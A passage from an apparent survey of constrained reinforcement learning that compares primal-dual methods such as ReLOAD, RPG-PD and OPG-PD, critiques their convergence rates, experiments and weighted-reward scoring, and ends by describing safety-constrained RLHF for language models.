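### Whether the recovered policy is a last iterate

Last-iterate convergence, in the plain sense of section one, concerns the policy that training ends with. Lu and colleagues' algorithm instead returns a policy computed after training from the initial policy and the final multiplier. Ding and colleagues made this distinction in 2023 between RPG-PD, whose guarantee holds for the training policies themselves, and dual methods that return a policy from a subroutine.

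The difference seems minor for the versions with a multiplier penalty. The tracking argument shows that every training policy stays close to the best response to its multiplier, and the final multiplier is close to the solution. The last training policy should therefore satisfy nearly the same guarantee without the recovery step, although the theorems do not cover this.

The version without the penalty instead averages the multiplier over all rounds and trains a policy against the average. This approach failed in section three, where all policies scored the same at μ*, but it works here because entropy breaks the tie. The guarantee does not cover the policies seen during training. That is acceptable for someone who only wants a single policy to deploy, but the training policies matter more for an agent that has to respect the limit while it learns.

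### The Slater and coverage conditions

The Slater condition, introduced in section one, requires some policy to stay below every cost limit by a margin ξ. It fails if a limit equals the lowest attainable cost, because no policy can then stay below that limit. For a single constraint, one can check the condition by training an agent only to minimise the cost.

Algorithms derive an interval for μ from this margin, and the interval can be much wider than necessary. In the two-state problem with a limit of 0.01, the safest policy has a margin of 0.01. If the designer knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound on μ* is 1/0.01 = 100, although μ* is still 1. The worst-case bounds grow with this interval, so a tight limit makes the guaranteed speed much lower than the problem requires.

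The coverage condition, which the augmented Lagrangian proof also needs, is that every state is a possible starting state. Ying and colleagues need it because the Lagrangian does not depend on what a policy does in states it never visits, so the curvature they rely on disappears there. Their bound on how sharply the dual function can bend is inversely proportional to the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. With 1,000 equally likely starting states and a discount factor of 0.99, the guaranteed minimum share is one in 100,000.

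Lu and colleagues avoid the condition by measuring the policy through its action values, which are defined in every state, visited or not, and change smoothly with the multiplier. The result therefore applies to a robot that always starts from the same pose, at least if its problem is small enough to represent in a table.

### Comparing the rates

The next table gives rates for tabular policies with exact gradients, counted in policy gradient evaluations and ignoring logarithmic factors. Most of the rates come from a compilation by Lu and colleagues. The table includes two methods that update both the policy and the Lagrange multiplier optimistically, *ReLOAD* and OPG-PD (the optimistic counterpart of RPG-PD).

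| Method | Constraints | Rate | Coverage needed | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz and colleagues, *ReLOAD* | several | not stated | no | – |
| Ding and colleagues, OPG-PD | one | log(1/ε) | yes | all optimal policies visit states equally often; constant may be huge |
| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | one | 1/ε⁶ | disputed | floor on probabilities |
| Müller and colleagues | several | 1/ε¹⁰ | no | fixed episode length |
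| Montenegro and colleagues | several | 1/ε² | yes | constant may be unbounded |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | several | 1/ε⁶ | yes | inner loop |
| Ying and colleagues | several | 1/ε² | yes | inner loop; log(1/ε) for one constraint |
| Gladin and colleagues | several | log(1/ε) | yes | inner loop; very small ε |
| Lu and colleagues, full inner loop | several | 1/ε² | no | recovery step |
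| Lu and colleagues, K policy steps | several | 1/ε^(2 + 3/2^K) | no | recovery step; accurate first policy |

The entry is disputed because Lu and colleagues list coverage as a requirement of RPG-PD, while Ding and colleagues, who proposed the method, write that it works without an exploratory starting distribution. The distance used in the proof weights each state by how often the solution visits it, which fits Ding and colleagues' claim.

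Rates also depend on what is counted. Mondal and Aggarwal count samples of experience, and in their comparison the method of Gladin and colleagues has a rate of 1/ε⁴ instead of log(1/ε). They also cite a lower bound of order 1/ε² samples for any method, so a logarithmic rate is possible only for a program that can evaluate policies exactly. Estimating from samples is much harder for the tracking argument, which requires each round's cost to be accurate to about ε³. For ε = 0.1 that is 0.001, which could take on the order of a million episodes per round to reach by averaging. Random errors partly cancel over many rounds, so the number actually needed is probably much lower.

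These rates are upper bounds on the time a method can take, and some are very loose. RPG-PD's proof assumes that every step overshoots by as much as the largest possible gradient allows. In the two-state problem, the overshoot shrinks as the pair approaches the saddle point, so the distance falls to zero instead of stopping at a level set by η/τ. The constants in Lu and colleagues' squaring argument depend on the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.99 and τ = 0.01, the argument helps only once the multiplier moves by less than about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per round. A method with a better exponent can therefore be slower at any accuracy needed in practice.

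Researchers who run these algorithms do not use the theoretical settings either. Müller and colleagues describe their theoretical settings as overly pessimistic and tune the parameters by experiment. Ding and colleagues ran RPG-PD with η = 0.1 and τ = 0.08. If the orders in their theorem were exact values, η would be τ² = 0.0064, about a sixteenth of the step size they used.

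## Tests in small problems with known solutions

The theoretical rates are a poor guide to how these methods behave at the step sizes researchers use. Experiments on small problems are more informative because a linear program or simple reasoning gives the optimal policy. Researchers can then measure how far each policy is from the optimal one during training, instead of judging convergence by whether a curve looks flat.

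### The two-state problem with a table

Moskovitz and colleagues trained tabular agents on the two-state problem from section three for 500 episodes. Each episode lasted 10 steps and began in a random state, and the discount factor was 0.9. The plain agent combined the exponential policy update with the ordinary multiplier update. *ReLOAD* used optimistic gradients in both updates. The plain agent's policy oscillated throughout, but the running average of its policies and multipliers converged. *ReLOAD*'s oscillations died out, and its current policy settled on the solution.

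Averaging a table of probabilities works in the two-state problem, although it usually does not, as section one explained. The rewarded action earns the same reward and leads to the same state wherever the agent takes it, so its advantage over the other action is equal in both states. If the policy starts with the same action probabilities in both states, every update keeps them the same. In that case d is the probability of the rewarded action, and averaging the table also averages d. Because each action has the same effects in both states, the agent never has to plan ahead. The problem therefore tests the interaction between policy and multiplier, but not the long-term effects of actions that make other CMDPs hard.

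Moskovitz and colleagues also tested past extra-gradient, a close relative of the optimistic update. In each round, the agent takes a trial step using the gradient from the previous trial point. It then measures the gradient at the new trial point and uses that gradient to take the real step from its position at the start of the round. One version used the exponential policy update, and another used ordinary gradient steps followed by a projection back onto valid probabilities. Both converged, so convergence does not depend on the exponential form.

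### The same problem with a neural network

For the neural version, the researchers replaced the table with a network with one hidden layer of 16 units and trained it for 30,000 episodes. The agent now had to estimate values from samples. Each policy update took five gradient steps, with a KL penalty that kept the new policy close to the old one. This penalty, called a trust region, plays the role of the distance term in mirror descent. *ReLOAD* again approached the saddle point. The plain agent circled it at a distance, and averaging its network weights did not help.

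Both agents also received an entropy bonus. At the solution the two actions are equally likely, which maximizes entropy, so the bonus pulls the policy towards the solution and does not change the solution itself. The plain agent failed even with this help. In most CMDPs the bonus would shift the solution, and this test cannot measure how much that would matter.

To find out which parts of *ReLOAD* were necessary, Moskovitz and colleagues changed one part at a time and tracked the distance to the saddle point. Without the trust region, the agent did not converge, probably because optimism works only if the steps are small enough. On the game xy, for example, optimistic steps by both sides converge only if the step size η is below about 0.58. Without the trust-region penalty, only the network's learning rate limits how far five gradient steps can move the policy.

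A simpler variant applied the optimistic formula directly to the gradients of the network's weights and did nearly as well as *ReLOAD*. This variant subtracts a gradient computed on the previous batch of experience, whereas *ReLOAD* evaluates its old and new value networks on the same batch. The optimistic gradient is twice the new estimate minus the old one, so it has five times the variance of a single estimate if their errors are independent and equal in size, but the same variance if the errors are identical. With only two states, successive batches are much alike, so the simpler variant loses little. Moskovitz and colleagues expected a larger gap in problems with many states.

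The quality of the value estimates mattered much more, but standard remedies improved them enough for *ReLOAD* to perform well. The researchers used batches of experience and replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which penalises large errors less heavily.

### Constrained Catch

In Catch, the paddle game from section two, the correct behaviour is easy to recognise. The plain agent either lingered in the costly columns on the left or ignored the balls that fell there, depending on its multiplier. *ReLOAD*'s multiplier settled, and the agent learned to wait on the right and move left only at the last moment to catch the ball.

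If the paddle moves one column per step, a trip from the right to the far left column takes three steps in the costly area, for a total cost of 0.6 against a limit of 1 per episode. An agent that waits can therefore catch a ball in the far left column and stay under the limit. The limit did not force either of the plain agent's mistakes, and the solution does not require randomising, unlike in the bandit-like two-state problem. The plain agent's average over training also converged here, but that average combines episodes of lingering with episodes of missed balls.

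Moskovitz and colleagues used a larger network for Catch, with two hidden layers of 32 units, but otherwise kept the settings from the two-state problem. This is modest evidence that *ReLOAD* does not need careful retuning for each task.

### A random CMDP

Ding and colleagues (2023) tested RPG-PD and OPG-PD on one randomly generated tabular CMDP. Rewards lay between 0 and 1 and costs between −1 and 1, and the expected discounted cost could not exceed zero. The discount factor was 0.9, so the total discounted reward could not exceed 10. A linear program gave 8.16 as the highest expected total within the cost limit.

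Ding and colleagues used a step size of 0.1 for every method and τ = 0.08 for RPG-PD. OPG-PD reached the optimal reward with almost no oscillation. RPG-PD oscillated at first and then settled slightly below the optimum, as expected of a regularised method. The natural policy gradient with an ordinary multiplier kept oscillating, and its last policy violated the constraint. PID control barely oscillated but earned far less reward than the others. The PID result is hard to interpret because the method depends heavily on its gains and the paper reports only one setting.

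For OPG-PD, they also measured the squared distance between the current and optimal action probabilities, summed over states. This distance shrank by a roughly constant fraction per step at step sizes of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which fits OPG-PD's log(1/ε) rate from section five, and it shrank fastest at 0.2. The errors in reward and cost still oscillated as they fell, but the swings became steadily smaller.

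RPG-PD was more sensitive to its settings. At η = 0.1, the oscillation died out for τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, but the cost kept oscillating for τ = 0.01. Reducing η to 0.01 made these swings less frequent but slowed convergence. Similarly, in the two-state problem, RPG-PD spirals inwards near the solution only if η is below about 8τ, so a step size of 0.1 is too large for τ = 0.01 but not for τ = 0.05. The threshold is probably different in the random problem.

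When Ding and colleagues tightened the limit by 0.1, both of their methods settled strictly inside the original one.

#### Comparisons with other designs

Ding and colleagues compared their methods with three dual methods, including the accelerated one by Ying and colleagues. They allowed 53 multiplier updates with 20 policy steps each, so every method took 1,060 policy steps. All three dual methods oscillated. However, the plots include every policy from the inner loops, and dual methods do not normally return those policies. The comparison is useful for studying behaviour during training, but it provides little evidence about the policy that a dual method would return.

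CRPO, another method in the comparison, has no multiplier. It improves the reward while the policy's cost is within the limit and switches to reducing the cost when it exceeds the limit. Its reward was slightly lower than OPG-PD's, and it oscillated mildly.

Ding and colleagues also ran *ReLOAD*, which converged at all three step sizes but more slowly than OPG-PD. Since they were proposing a competing method, their finding that *ReLOAD* converges is in one way better evidence than its own designers' tests. Their ranking by speed is less convincing, because the same step size can change the policy by different amounts in the two methods. Suppose one of two actions has a probability of 1 per cent and a value 1 higher than the other's. With η = 0.1, *ReLOAD*'s exponential update raises that probability to about 1.1 per cent, while OPG-PD raises it to 6 per cent, because it adds η times each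 action's value to the action's probability and then moves the result to the nearest valid set of probabilities. A larger step size might have helped *ReLOAD* converge as quickly as OPG-PD.

Ding and colleagues also used different measures of policy error, KL divergence for *ReLOAD* and squared distance for OPG-PD, so only the errors in reward and cost are directly comparable.

### A two-armed bandit

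Lu and colleagues began their paper on dual descent with a two-armed bandit, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two actions that have no later effects. One arm gives a reward of 1, and the agent may choose it at most 30 per cent of the time. This is the earlier two-state problem with a limit of 0.3 instead of 0.5.

The natural policy gradient with an ordinary multiplier oscillated over 1,000 rounds. Near the solution, its step sizes make it spiral outwards, completing a turn about every 46 rounds. Lu and colleagues' method, with one policy step per multiplier update, converged. They used 0.01 for the entropy weight, the multiplier penalty and the multiplier step size. If the multiplier starts at zero, it rises by about 0.007 per round and gets close to 1 after roughly 140 rounds. The policy then settles within a few dozen rounds.

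Lu and colleagues describe the final violation as zero, but by calculation the multiplier penalty leaves the agent choosing the rewarded arm about 31 per cent of the time. The method therefore converges to within about one percentage point of the limit. They did not run *ReLOAD* on the bandit.

### Two grid worlds with tuned rivals

In their larger comparison, Lu and colleagues tested their method against five others, including *ReLOAD*, in two small grid worlds. Constrained Cliff World has 21 states and four actions, and the agent has to reach a goal without falling into a chasm. Lu and colleagues say that both falling and reaching the goal count towards the cost, so reward and cost conflict much as in the two-state problem.

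In Constrained Deep Sea Treasure, which has 25 states and two actions, the agent moves down one row at a time and must keep to the right to reach a treasure. Two landmines add to the cost. The limit, converted to a cost, is 0.01, very close to the lowest possible cost of zero. Limits this extreme rarely cause visible oscillation, so Cliff World is probably the better test of whether a method can suppress it.

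Each method had a budget of about 1,000 policy steps. Lu and colleagues tuned the methods by grid search, but the number of settings varied widely:

| Method | What the search varied | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, dual descent with one policy step | multiplier step size | 4 |
| Lu and colleagues, augmented Lagrangian | policy step size | 3 |
| Moskovitz and colleagues, *ReLOAD* | both step sizes | 25 |
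| Ding and colleagues, RPG-PD | both step sizes, entropy weight | 75 |
| Müller and colleagues | both step sizes, entropy weight | 75 |
| Ying and colleagues | multiplier step size, entropy weight | 16 |

For *ReLOAD*, the step sizes ranged from 0.01 to 100 on each side. From each grid, Lu and colleagues selected the setting whose final policy came closest to the best reward without exceeding the limit by more than 0.001. They report that their dual descent method converged fastest and did not oscillate. They do not rank the other five methods.

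The selection rule uses only the final policy, so it can select a run that happens to stop when the policy is near the solution. In the cycle from section three, the policy is within 0.05 of the solution in about four of every 64 steps. If 25 such runs each stopped at a random point in the cycle, the chance that at least one would end within 0.05 is about 80 per cent. A good final score after a grid search is therefore weak evidence of convergence unless the whole training curve supports it.

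Lu and colleagues tried only four settings for their own method, which might favor its rivals, but they also tuned it by fixing its entropy weight and multiplier penalty at 0.0001, a hundredth of the values they used for the bandit. The same four settings would all fail on the two-state problem with values scaled as in section three. At multiplier step sizes of 0.0001 and 0.001, the multiplier would need about 20,000 and 2,000 rounds to climb from zero to 1, and only 950 are available. At 0.01 and 0.1, it would reach 1 in time, but the policy would then keep swinging from one side of the limit to the other.

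The comparison also leaves out OPG-PD, which converged faster than *ReLOAD* in Ding and colleagues' test. *ReLOAD* was the only method compared that used optimistic updates for both the policy and the multiplier, so the result does not show that dual descent is faster than optimistic methods in general.

In all these comparisons, the researchers who ran the test also designed the winning method. They knew their own method best and chose the problem, the grid and the measure of success, so the results are better evidence of whether a method can converge than of which method is fastest.

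The tabular comparisons are also limited because they use exact gradients. A program given every transition probability can compute action values without sampling error, which helps some methods more than others. Lu and colleagues' policy step makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/τ). At τ = 0.0001, an error of 0.001 in the difference between two action values would change the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 22,000. *ReLOAD* is also sensitive to value errors, but Moskovitz and colleagues at least tested it with estimated values. A ranking based on exact values could easily change if every method had to learn from samples.

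## Tests with neural networks on simulated robots

For a walking robot, no linear program gives the best policy, and the agent has to estimate values from its own experience. To test *ReLOAD* in this setting, Moskovitz and colleagues built it into two existing deep learning agents. One was IMPALA, the distributed algorithm from section two, which learns mostly from recent experience. The other was DMPO (distributional maximum a posteriori policy optimisation), which stores experience and reuses it many times.

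### How optimism fits into a deep agent

A deep agent trains a value network alongside its policy. This network estimates the long-run value Q of an action under the penalised reward r0 − μr1. *ReLOAD* also keeps a copy of the network from the previous round. Round k goes roughly as follows.

1. The agent takes a batch of states and actions from its experience.
2. It evaluates the current and the previous value network on this same batch, which gives Q_k and Q_{k−1}. The older values still reflect the older multiplier.
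3. For every sampled action, it computes the optimistic value 2Q_k − Q_{k−1}.
4. It shifts the policy towards actions with high optimistic values, while a trust region keeps the new policy close to the old one.
5. It updates the multiplier with twice the current excess cost minus the previous excess.
6. The current value network becomes the stored copy, and training continues.

Suppose that straightening the knees brings one more unit of long-run reward and one more unit of long-run cost than bending them. If the multiplier rises from 0.9 in the last round to 1.0 in this one, the penalised advantage of straightening falls from 0.1 to zero. The optimistic advantage is 2 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1, which is what the penalised advantage will be if the multiplier rises by another 0.1. The robot therefore starts to bend its knees a round earlier than it would with ordinary updates.

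DMPO is easy to adapt for this change. It multiplies the probability of each sampled action by an exponential factor that grows with the action's value, then fits the policy network to the result under a limit on the KL divergence. This is close to the mirror descent update from section one, so the optimistic value can replace Q. IMPALA uses an ordinary policy gradient and needs an added KL penalty.

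The trust region matters because the optimistic value relies on the next change resembling the last one, which a large jump in the policy prevents. With a KL limit of 0.02, a policy that chooses each of two actions 50 per cent of the time can move to choosing one of them about 60 per cent of the time in one update.

#### Why a stored gradient is not enough

The simpler variant from the last section, which subtracts a stored gradient, can go wrong when successive batches contain different states.

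For example, suppose a robot spends half its time in standing states, where the gradient for some weight is 1, and half in lying states, where it is 3. Suppose also that nothing has changed since the last round, so the optimistic gradient should equal the average, 2. If 60 per cent of the last batch and 40 per cent of the current one came from standing states, the measured gradients are 1.8 and 2.2. Subtracting the stored gradient gives 2 × 2.2 − 1.8 = 2.6. Evaluating both networks on the current batch gives 2 × 2.2 − 2.2 = 2.2, so the sampling error remains but does not grow.

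If the two estimates have equal variance, the optimistic estimate has (5 − 4ρ) times the variance of a single estimate, where ρ is the correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.9 gives a factor of 1.4. But an agent that draws batches at random from a large store of experience can get quite different batches in successive rounds, which lowers the correlation.

Using the same batch does not remove every error, because the difference between the two networks also includes whatever the value network has learned in between, correctly or not. If a bad update raises the estimate for one action from its true value of 5 to 6, the optimistic value is 7, which doubles the error. This is probably one reason *ReLOAD* depended so heavily on good value estimates in the two-state problem.

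#### Memory and computation

The extra memory holds one copy of the value network and the previous excess cost for each constraint. Training with a common optimiser such as Adam already stores four numbers for each weight (the weight, its gradient and two running averages), and the copy adds a fifth.

The agent has to evaluate the old network on each batch but does not train it. By the usual rule of thumb, computing gradients takes about twice as long as evaluating a network, so the extra evaluation adds about a third to the time spent training the value network. Simulating the robot and training the policy network take about as long as before. This overhead is small compared with that of storing a mixture policy.

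### The Oscillating Control Suite

Moskovitz and colleagues assembled the Oscillating Control Suite from five constrained DeepMind Control Suite tasks, including Walker with the height limit and Reacher with the minimum speed. They picked tasks that made standard agents oscillate, so the suite is good for testing whether a remedy works but poor for estimating how much it would help on a typical problem.

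The researchers compared optimistic agents with agents that used the plain updates, and also included PID control of the multiplier as a baseline. They trained each agent with eight seeds. The plain and optimistic agents share a base algorithm, so comparing them tests optimism fairly directly. The effect appeared with two very different base algorithms, which makes it less likely to depend on the details of either one.

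The PID baseline is less informative about what PID control could do after tuning, because its gains came from earlier work and were not tuned for these tasks. The right gains depend on the units of the cost. If an engineer records height in decimetres instead of metres, every excess over the limit becomes ten times as large, and each unit of multiplier also has ten times the effect on the policy, so the gains must be a hundred times smaller to produce the same behaviour.

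#### The kneeling walk

On Walker, the optimistic agent learned to walk in a kneeling position. This gait can stay near the height limit throughout the episode, which a mixture of walking upright and lying flat cannot do, and it can also earn more reward than the mixture.

Suppose that the two-gait robot from section one gains a third gait, kneeling, with reward 0.7 and height 0.5. The limit is still 0.5. Mixing the first two gaits earns at most 0.5, so kneeling all the time is now the best policy. For a given multiplier μ, the three gaits have these penalised rewards:

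| Gait | Penalised reward | Best when |
|---|---|---|
| Walking upright | 1 − μ | μ is below 0.6 |
| Kneeling | 0.7 − 0.5μ | μ is between 0.6 and 1.4 |
| Lying flat | 0 | μ is above 1.4 |

This problem is easier than the one with two gaits because the right policy is the only best response for a range of multipliers. The multiplier also stops changing once the robot kneels at exactly the limit. An agent that already knew all three gaits could settle even with plain updates.

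The plain agent may have failed because its multiplier never stayed in this range long enough for it to learn to kneel. While the robot stands, its height is 0.5 above the limit, so at a multiplier step size of 0.01 the multiplier crosses the range from 0.6 to 1.4 in 160 rounds. If learning a new gait takes thousands of rounds, the penalty will make lying flat the better option long before the robot can kneel well. Lying flat is easy to learn, and when the multiplier falls again, the robot goes back to the upright walk it already knows.

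On this account, the optimistic agent succeeds because smaller swings keep the multiplier in the useful range for longer. If so, an ordinary agent trained with the multiplier fixed at, say, 1 should also learn to kneel. If it did, optimistic updates would help find the right penalty but would not be needed to learn the gait.

There is another reason to suspect that optimism alone does not explain the results on the robots. In the game xy, when both sides take optimistic steps and each swing lasts N updates, each swing is smaller than the last by a fraction of about 20/N, for large N. If a swing takes 1,000 updates, that is a reduction of only 2 per cent, and the swings take about 117 repetitions to shrink tenfold, or more than a thousand if a swing takes 10,000 updates.

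A robot that changes gait slowly would therefore keep oscillating for a very long time if its problem resembled xy. But in continuous control, a robot can bend its knees by any amount, and the reward usually falls slowly at first and then faster as it crouches lower. This gives the Lagrangian some of the curvature that xy lacks and that makes even plain gradient steps converge. The optimistic update may only need to add the damping that this curvature doesn't provide, which would also explain why tasks differ so much in how strongly they oscillate.

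### The Real-World RL Suite

The Oscillating Control Suite was new, so other groups had not published results on it. To compare *ReLOAD* with other groups' agents, Moskovitz and colleagues used the Real-World RL Suite, where the evidence for *ReLOAD* is mixed.

*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) demonstrates a simple method for handling the suite's constraints by mixing the task reward with a constraint reward, given for obeying the constraints, in a chosen proportion. As the constraint reward gets more weight, the agent quickly starts to obey. The paper uses the experiment to illustrate how often doing the task conflicts with obeying the constraints.

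The rival agents came from Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*. They used four of the suite's tasks: swinging up a pole on a moving cart (Cartpole), and walking with a two-legged, a four-legged and a humanoid robot. The difficulty depends on the safety coefficient, where lower values make the constraint easier to violate, and on the limit θ, which sets how much violation a robot may accumulate.

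All the agents use D4PG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous control. RC-D4PG adds the ordinary multiplier update, with the multiplier starting at zero. RS-D4PG uses a fixed penalty weight that the researchers chose in advance, so it has information that the others must learn.

A third agent, MetaL, adapts the multiplier's learning rate during training. After each update, it measures the value network's prediction error on held-out experience and changes the learning rate in the direction that would have reduced this error. When the cost is over the limit, the learning rate usually rises if the penalised return is higher than predicted and usually falls if it is lower, in which case the multiplier grows more slowly. Calian and colleagues report that MetaL outperformed their other agents across tasks and limits.

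#### Results on Walker

On Walker's hardest setting, with a safety coefficient of 0.05 and a limit of 0.057, *ReLOAD* had a higher weighted reward than RC-D4PG, where weighted reward is the task reward minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. But its constraint violation was more than nine times as large. The penalty, inferred from the reported figures, is about 2.7 reward points per unit of violation. Adding it back to the weighted rewards gives the approximate task rewards in the last column.

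| Agent | Weighted reward | Violation | Penalty at 2.7 per unit | Implied task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReLOAD* | 367.0 | 157.0 | 424 | 791 |
| RC-D4PG | 268.7 | 16.6 | 45 | 314 |

*ReLOAD* earned about 477 more points of task reward than RC-D4PG, but its violation was about 140 units higher. It therefore scores higher overall only if a unit of violation is weighted at less than 477/140, or about 3.4 points. It ranks first at the weight of 2.7, but RC-D4PG would rank first at any weight above 3.4. RC-D4PG's result is clearly better for someone who needs the robot to obey its limit, although it did not fully obey the limit either.

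With a safety coefficient of 0.3 and the same limit, *ReLOAD* had a weighted reward of 938.3, against 978.4 for RC-D4PG, and again violated the constraint more, so a heavier penalty would only increase RC-D4PG's lead. Both scores are close to the task's maximum of 1,000, which suggests that obeying the limit reduces reward only slightly. As section two described, such settings rarely cause oscillation, so an optimistic update has little to correct.

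#### Limits that no policy can meet

Calian and colleagues deliberately included some tasks with limits that no policy can satisfy, because engineers often set a limit without knowing whether it is attainable. Their example is a product manager who wants to raise one performance measure without letting another fall by more than roughly X per cent, where X may be a guess.

If no policy can meet the limit, the CMDP has no solution and its Lagrangian has no saddle point, so the convergence theorems do not apply. The multiplier keeps rising unless the program caps it. Optimistic updates do not prevent this, because the accumulated excess over the limit still grows. An agent that fails on these tasks may therefore be failing for a reason unrelated to oscillation.

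Walker's hardest setting may be one of these cases. Neither *ReLOAD* nor RC-D4PG met the limit, but their results alone do not show whether another policy could. Training an agent only to minimise the cost would be a reasonable check before comparing methods.

### What the weighted reward measures

Moskovitz and colleagues calculated the weighted reward as

v0 − μ̂ max(0, v1 − θ)

where μ̂ is an estimate of the optimal multiplier μ*, which they based on the baselines. A single score is convenient when agents differ in both reward and cost, and μ* is a natural choice of weight because it measures how much reward the constraint costs at the margin. But this choice has an awkward consequence, even when the estimate is perfect.

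For the original two-gait robot, μ* is 1. A policy that is upright for a share p of the time has a weighted reward of

p − max(0, p − 0.5)

The score rises to 0.5 at p = 0.5, the correct policy, and stays there as p increases. A robot that always walks upright, at twice the allowed height, therefore gets the same score as one that obeys the limit. This is another example of the scalarisation fallacy from section one, so the score alone cannot show whether the agent solved the problem.

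A small error in the estimate then determines which policy scores higher. Always walking upright scores 0.55 at a weight of 0.9, which beats the correct policy, but only 0.45 at a weight of 1.1, which loses to it. Overestimating the multiplier is safer than underestimating it, because at any weight above μ*, every policy that breaks the limit scores lower than the best policy that obeys it.

The score also depends on whether the robot's height is averaged before or after scoring. If a robot is upright in half of the rounds and flat in the other half, averaging its height first gives no excess over the limit, so the robot gets the full score of 0.5. Scoring each round separately and then averaging gives 0.25, because the upright rounds score 0.5 and the flat ones score zero. Only the second procedure lowers an oscillating agent's score, and it does so because of the time the robot spends lying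 down, not the time it spends over the limit.

#### Walker and Cartpole

The implied weight is about 0.04 on Cartpole and 2.7 on Walker. The 140 extra units of violation from Walker's hardest setting take 379 points off the score on Walker, but would take off fewer than 6 on Cartpole. A Cartpole agent can so rank well while largely ignoring its constraint, and a difference of a few points between agents may be due to chance.

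A low weight is not necessarily a mistake. If μ* really is 0.04, loosening the limit by 100 units would raise the best achievable reward by at most 4 points. Obeying the limit therefore gives up almost no reward, which is a reason to expect a good agent to obey it. Violations still matter just as much, because the harm they do, such as wear on a motor, is not counted in the task reward.

The weighted reward would be easier to defend if the weight were based on how much a designer minds violations. That would fit how Calian and colleagues treat their limits, as soft constraints that are undesirable but not catastrophic to break. A designer who would give up 50 points of reward to avoid 10 units of violation should use a weight of 5, whatever the optimal multiplier is. On Walker's hardest setting, that designer would prefer RC-D4PG. If the agent must obey a limit, it is simpler to compare rewards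 only among agents that obey it.

Basing the weight on the baselines adds another problem. If a baseline is still oscillating, its multiplier depends on when training stops, and if the limit cannot be met, there is no finite μ* to estimate. Reporting reward and violation separately avoids choosing a weight and lets readers calculate the weight at which the ranking changes.

### Different base agents

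In the comparison on the Real-World RL Suite, the agents also differ in their base algorithm. The *ReLOAD* agent used DMPO, while RC-D4PG, RS-D4PG and MetaL all used D4PG. A difference in results on a task may therefore come from the optimistic update or from the base algorithm.

D4PG learns a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state, while DMPO learns a probability for every action. This difference could matter for constraints. In the two-armed bandit from section six, the only deterministic policy that obeys the limit never chooses the rewarded arm. A deterministic policy is probably less of a disadvantage on a walking robot, which can often use an intermediate movement instead of mixing two extremes.

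A *ReLOAD* agent could also avoid the delay caused by RC-D4PG's stored costs (see section two) even without optimistic updates. A fairer test would compare DMPO with and without optimistic updates at the same limits, as in the Oscillating Control Suite, or add optimism to RC-D4PG.

### Later tests

A brief search found no independent test of *ReLOAD* on simulated robots, and no 2025 or 2026 paper on deep constrained reinforcement learning for robots that used it as a method or a baseline. The evidence that it stops oscillation in robots therefore comes mainly from its designers' own experiments. The newer robot papers discussed in earlier sections mostly try other remedies, such as augmented Lagrangians and modified controllers.

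Lu and colleagues used *ReLOAD* as a baseline in 2026, but only in two grid worlds, where a program can compute action values exactly. Their dual descent method would be a natural one to compare with ReLOAD on simulated robots. In its general form, it only requires an algorithm that solves a reinforcement learning problem with an entropy bonus, and several deep learning algorithms already do this. The multiplier's update would stay the same.

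The theory gives little assurance that this would work with a neural network's estimates. If each value estimate is off by at most e, the bound that Lu and colleagues use allows the logarithm of an action's probability to be wrong by up to

4e/(τ(1 − γ)²)

at the policy step size in their main theorems, even after unlimited policy steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, an entropy weight of 0.01 and a value error of 0.001, this is 4,000, which rules out nothing. Keeping the error in the logarithm below 0.1 would require value estimates accurate to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. A worst-case bound can be far too pessimistic, as the earlier comparisons of rates showed, so only experiments can show whether the method tolerates ordinary network errors.

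*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) is the closest later use of optimistic updates for both the policy and the Lagrange multipliers. It applies them to training language models under safety constraints.

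## Optimistic updates in constrained training of language models

Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and the language model learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single score works badly when aims conflict, because the most helpful answer to a question about making poison is also the most harmful. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues therefore train a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, and limit the expected cost. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that this limit turns the Markov decision process of ordinary RLHF into a constrained one.

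### Human feedback as a CMDP

In the simplest version, the state is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and the episode ends after that response. v0 is the average score from the reward model, and v1 is the average score from the cost model.

A reward model usually assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability 1/(1 + e^(R(b) − R(a))), so a one-point lead in score gives a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. Because this probability depends only on the difference in score, comparisons alone cannot fix a zero point, which a limit needs. The cost model therefore also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. Training pushes the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below, as *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes. The limit still applies to the average cost, so 99 responses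 with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of 99.

The full problem has one more term:

minimise −v0(π) + β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to v1(π) ≤ θ

π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the new model near it. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model eventually lowers the score from a better one.

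In 2023, Moskovitz and a different group of colleagues used a constraint to address reward over-optimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of their method that first looks for the reward-model score beyond which further gains no longer reflect real improvement. The agent then stays as close as it can to the starting model while reaching that score. The KL term is the objective and the reward is the constraint, so the best response to a multiplier μ is proportional to π_ref e^(μR), and μ takes the place of 1/β.

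Dai and colleagues update the language model and the multiplier in turn. They add half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. They also divide the policy's loss by 1 + μ, which keeps a large multiplier from producing huge policy steps. They estimate v1 with a moving average of recent costs, which reduces noise but adds some delay.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, writes out the multiplier's step:

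log μ_{k+1} = log μ_k + η μ_k (v1 − θ)

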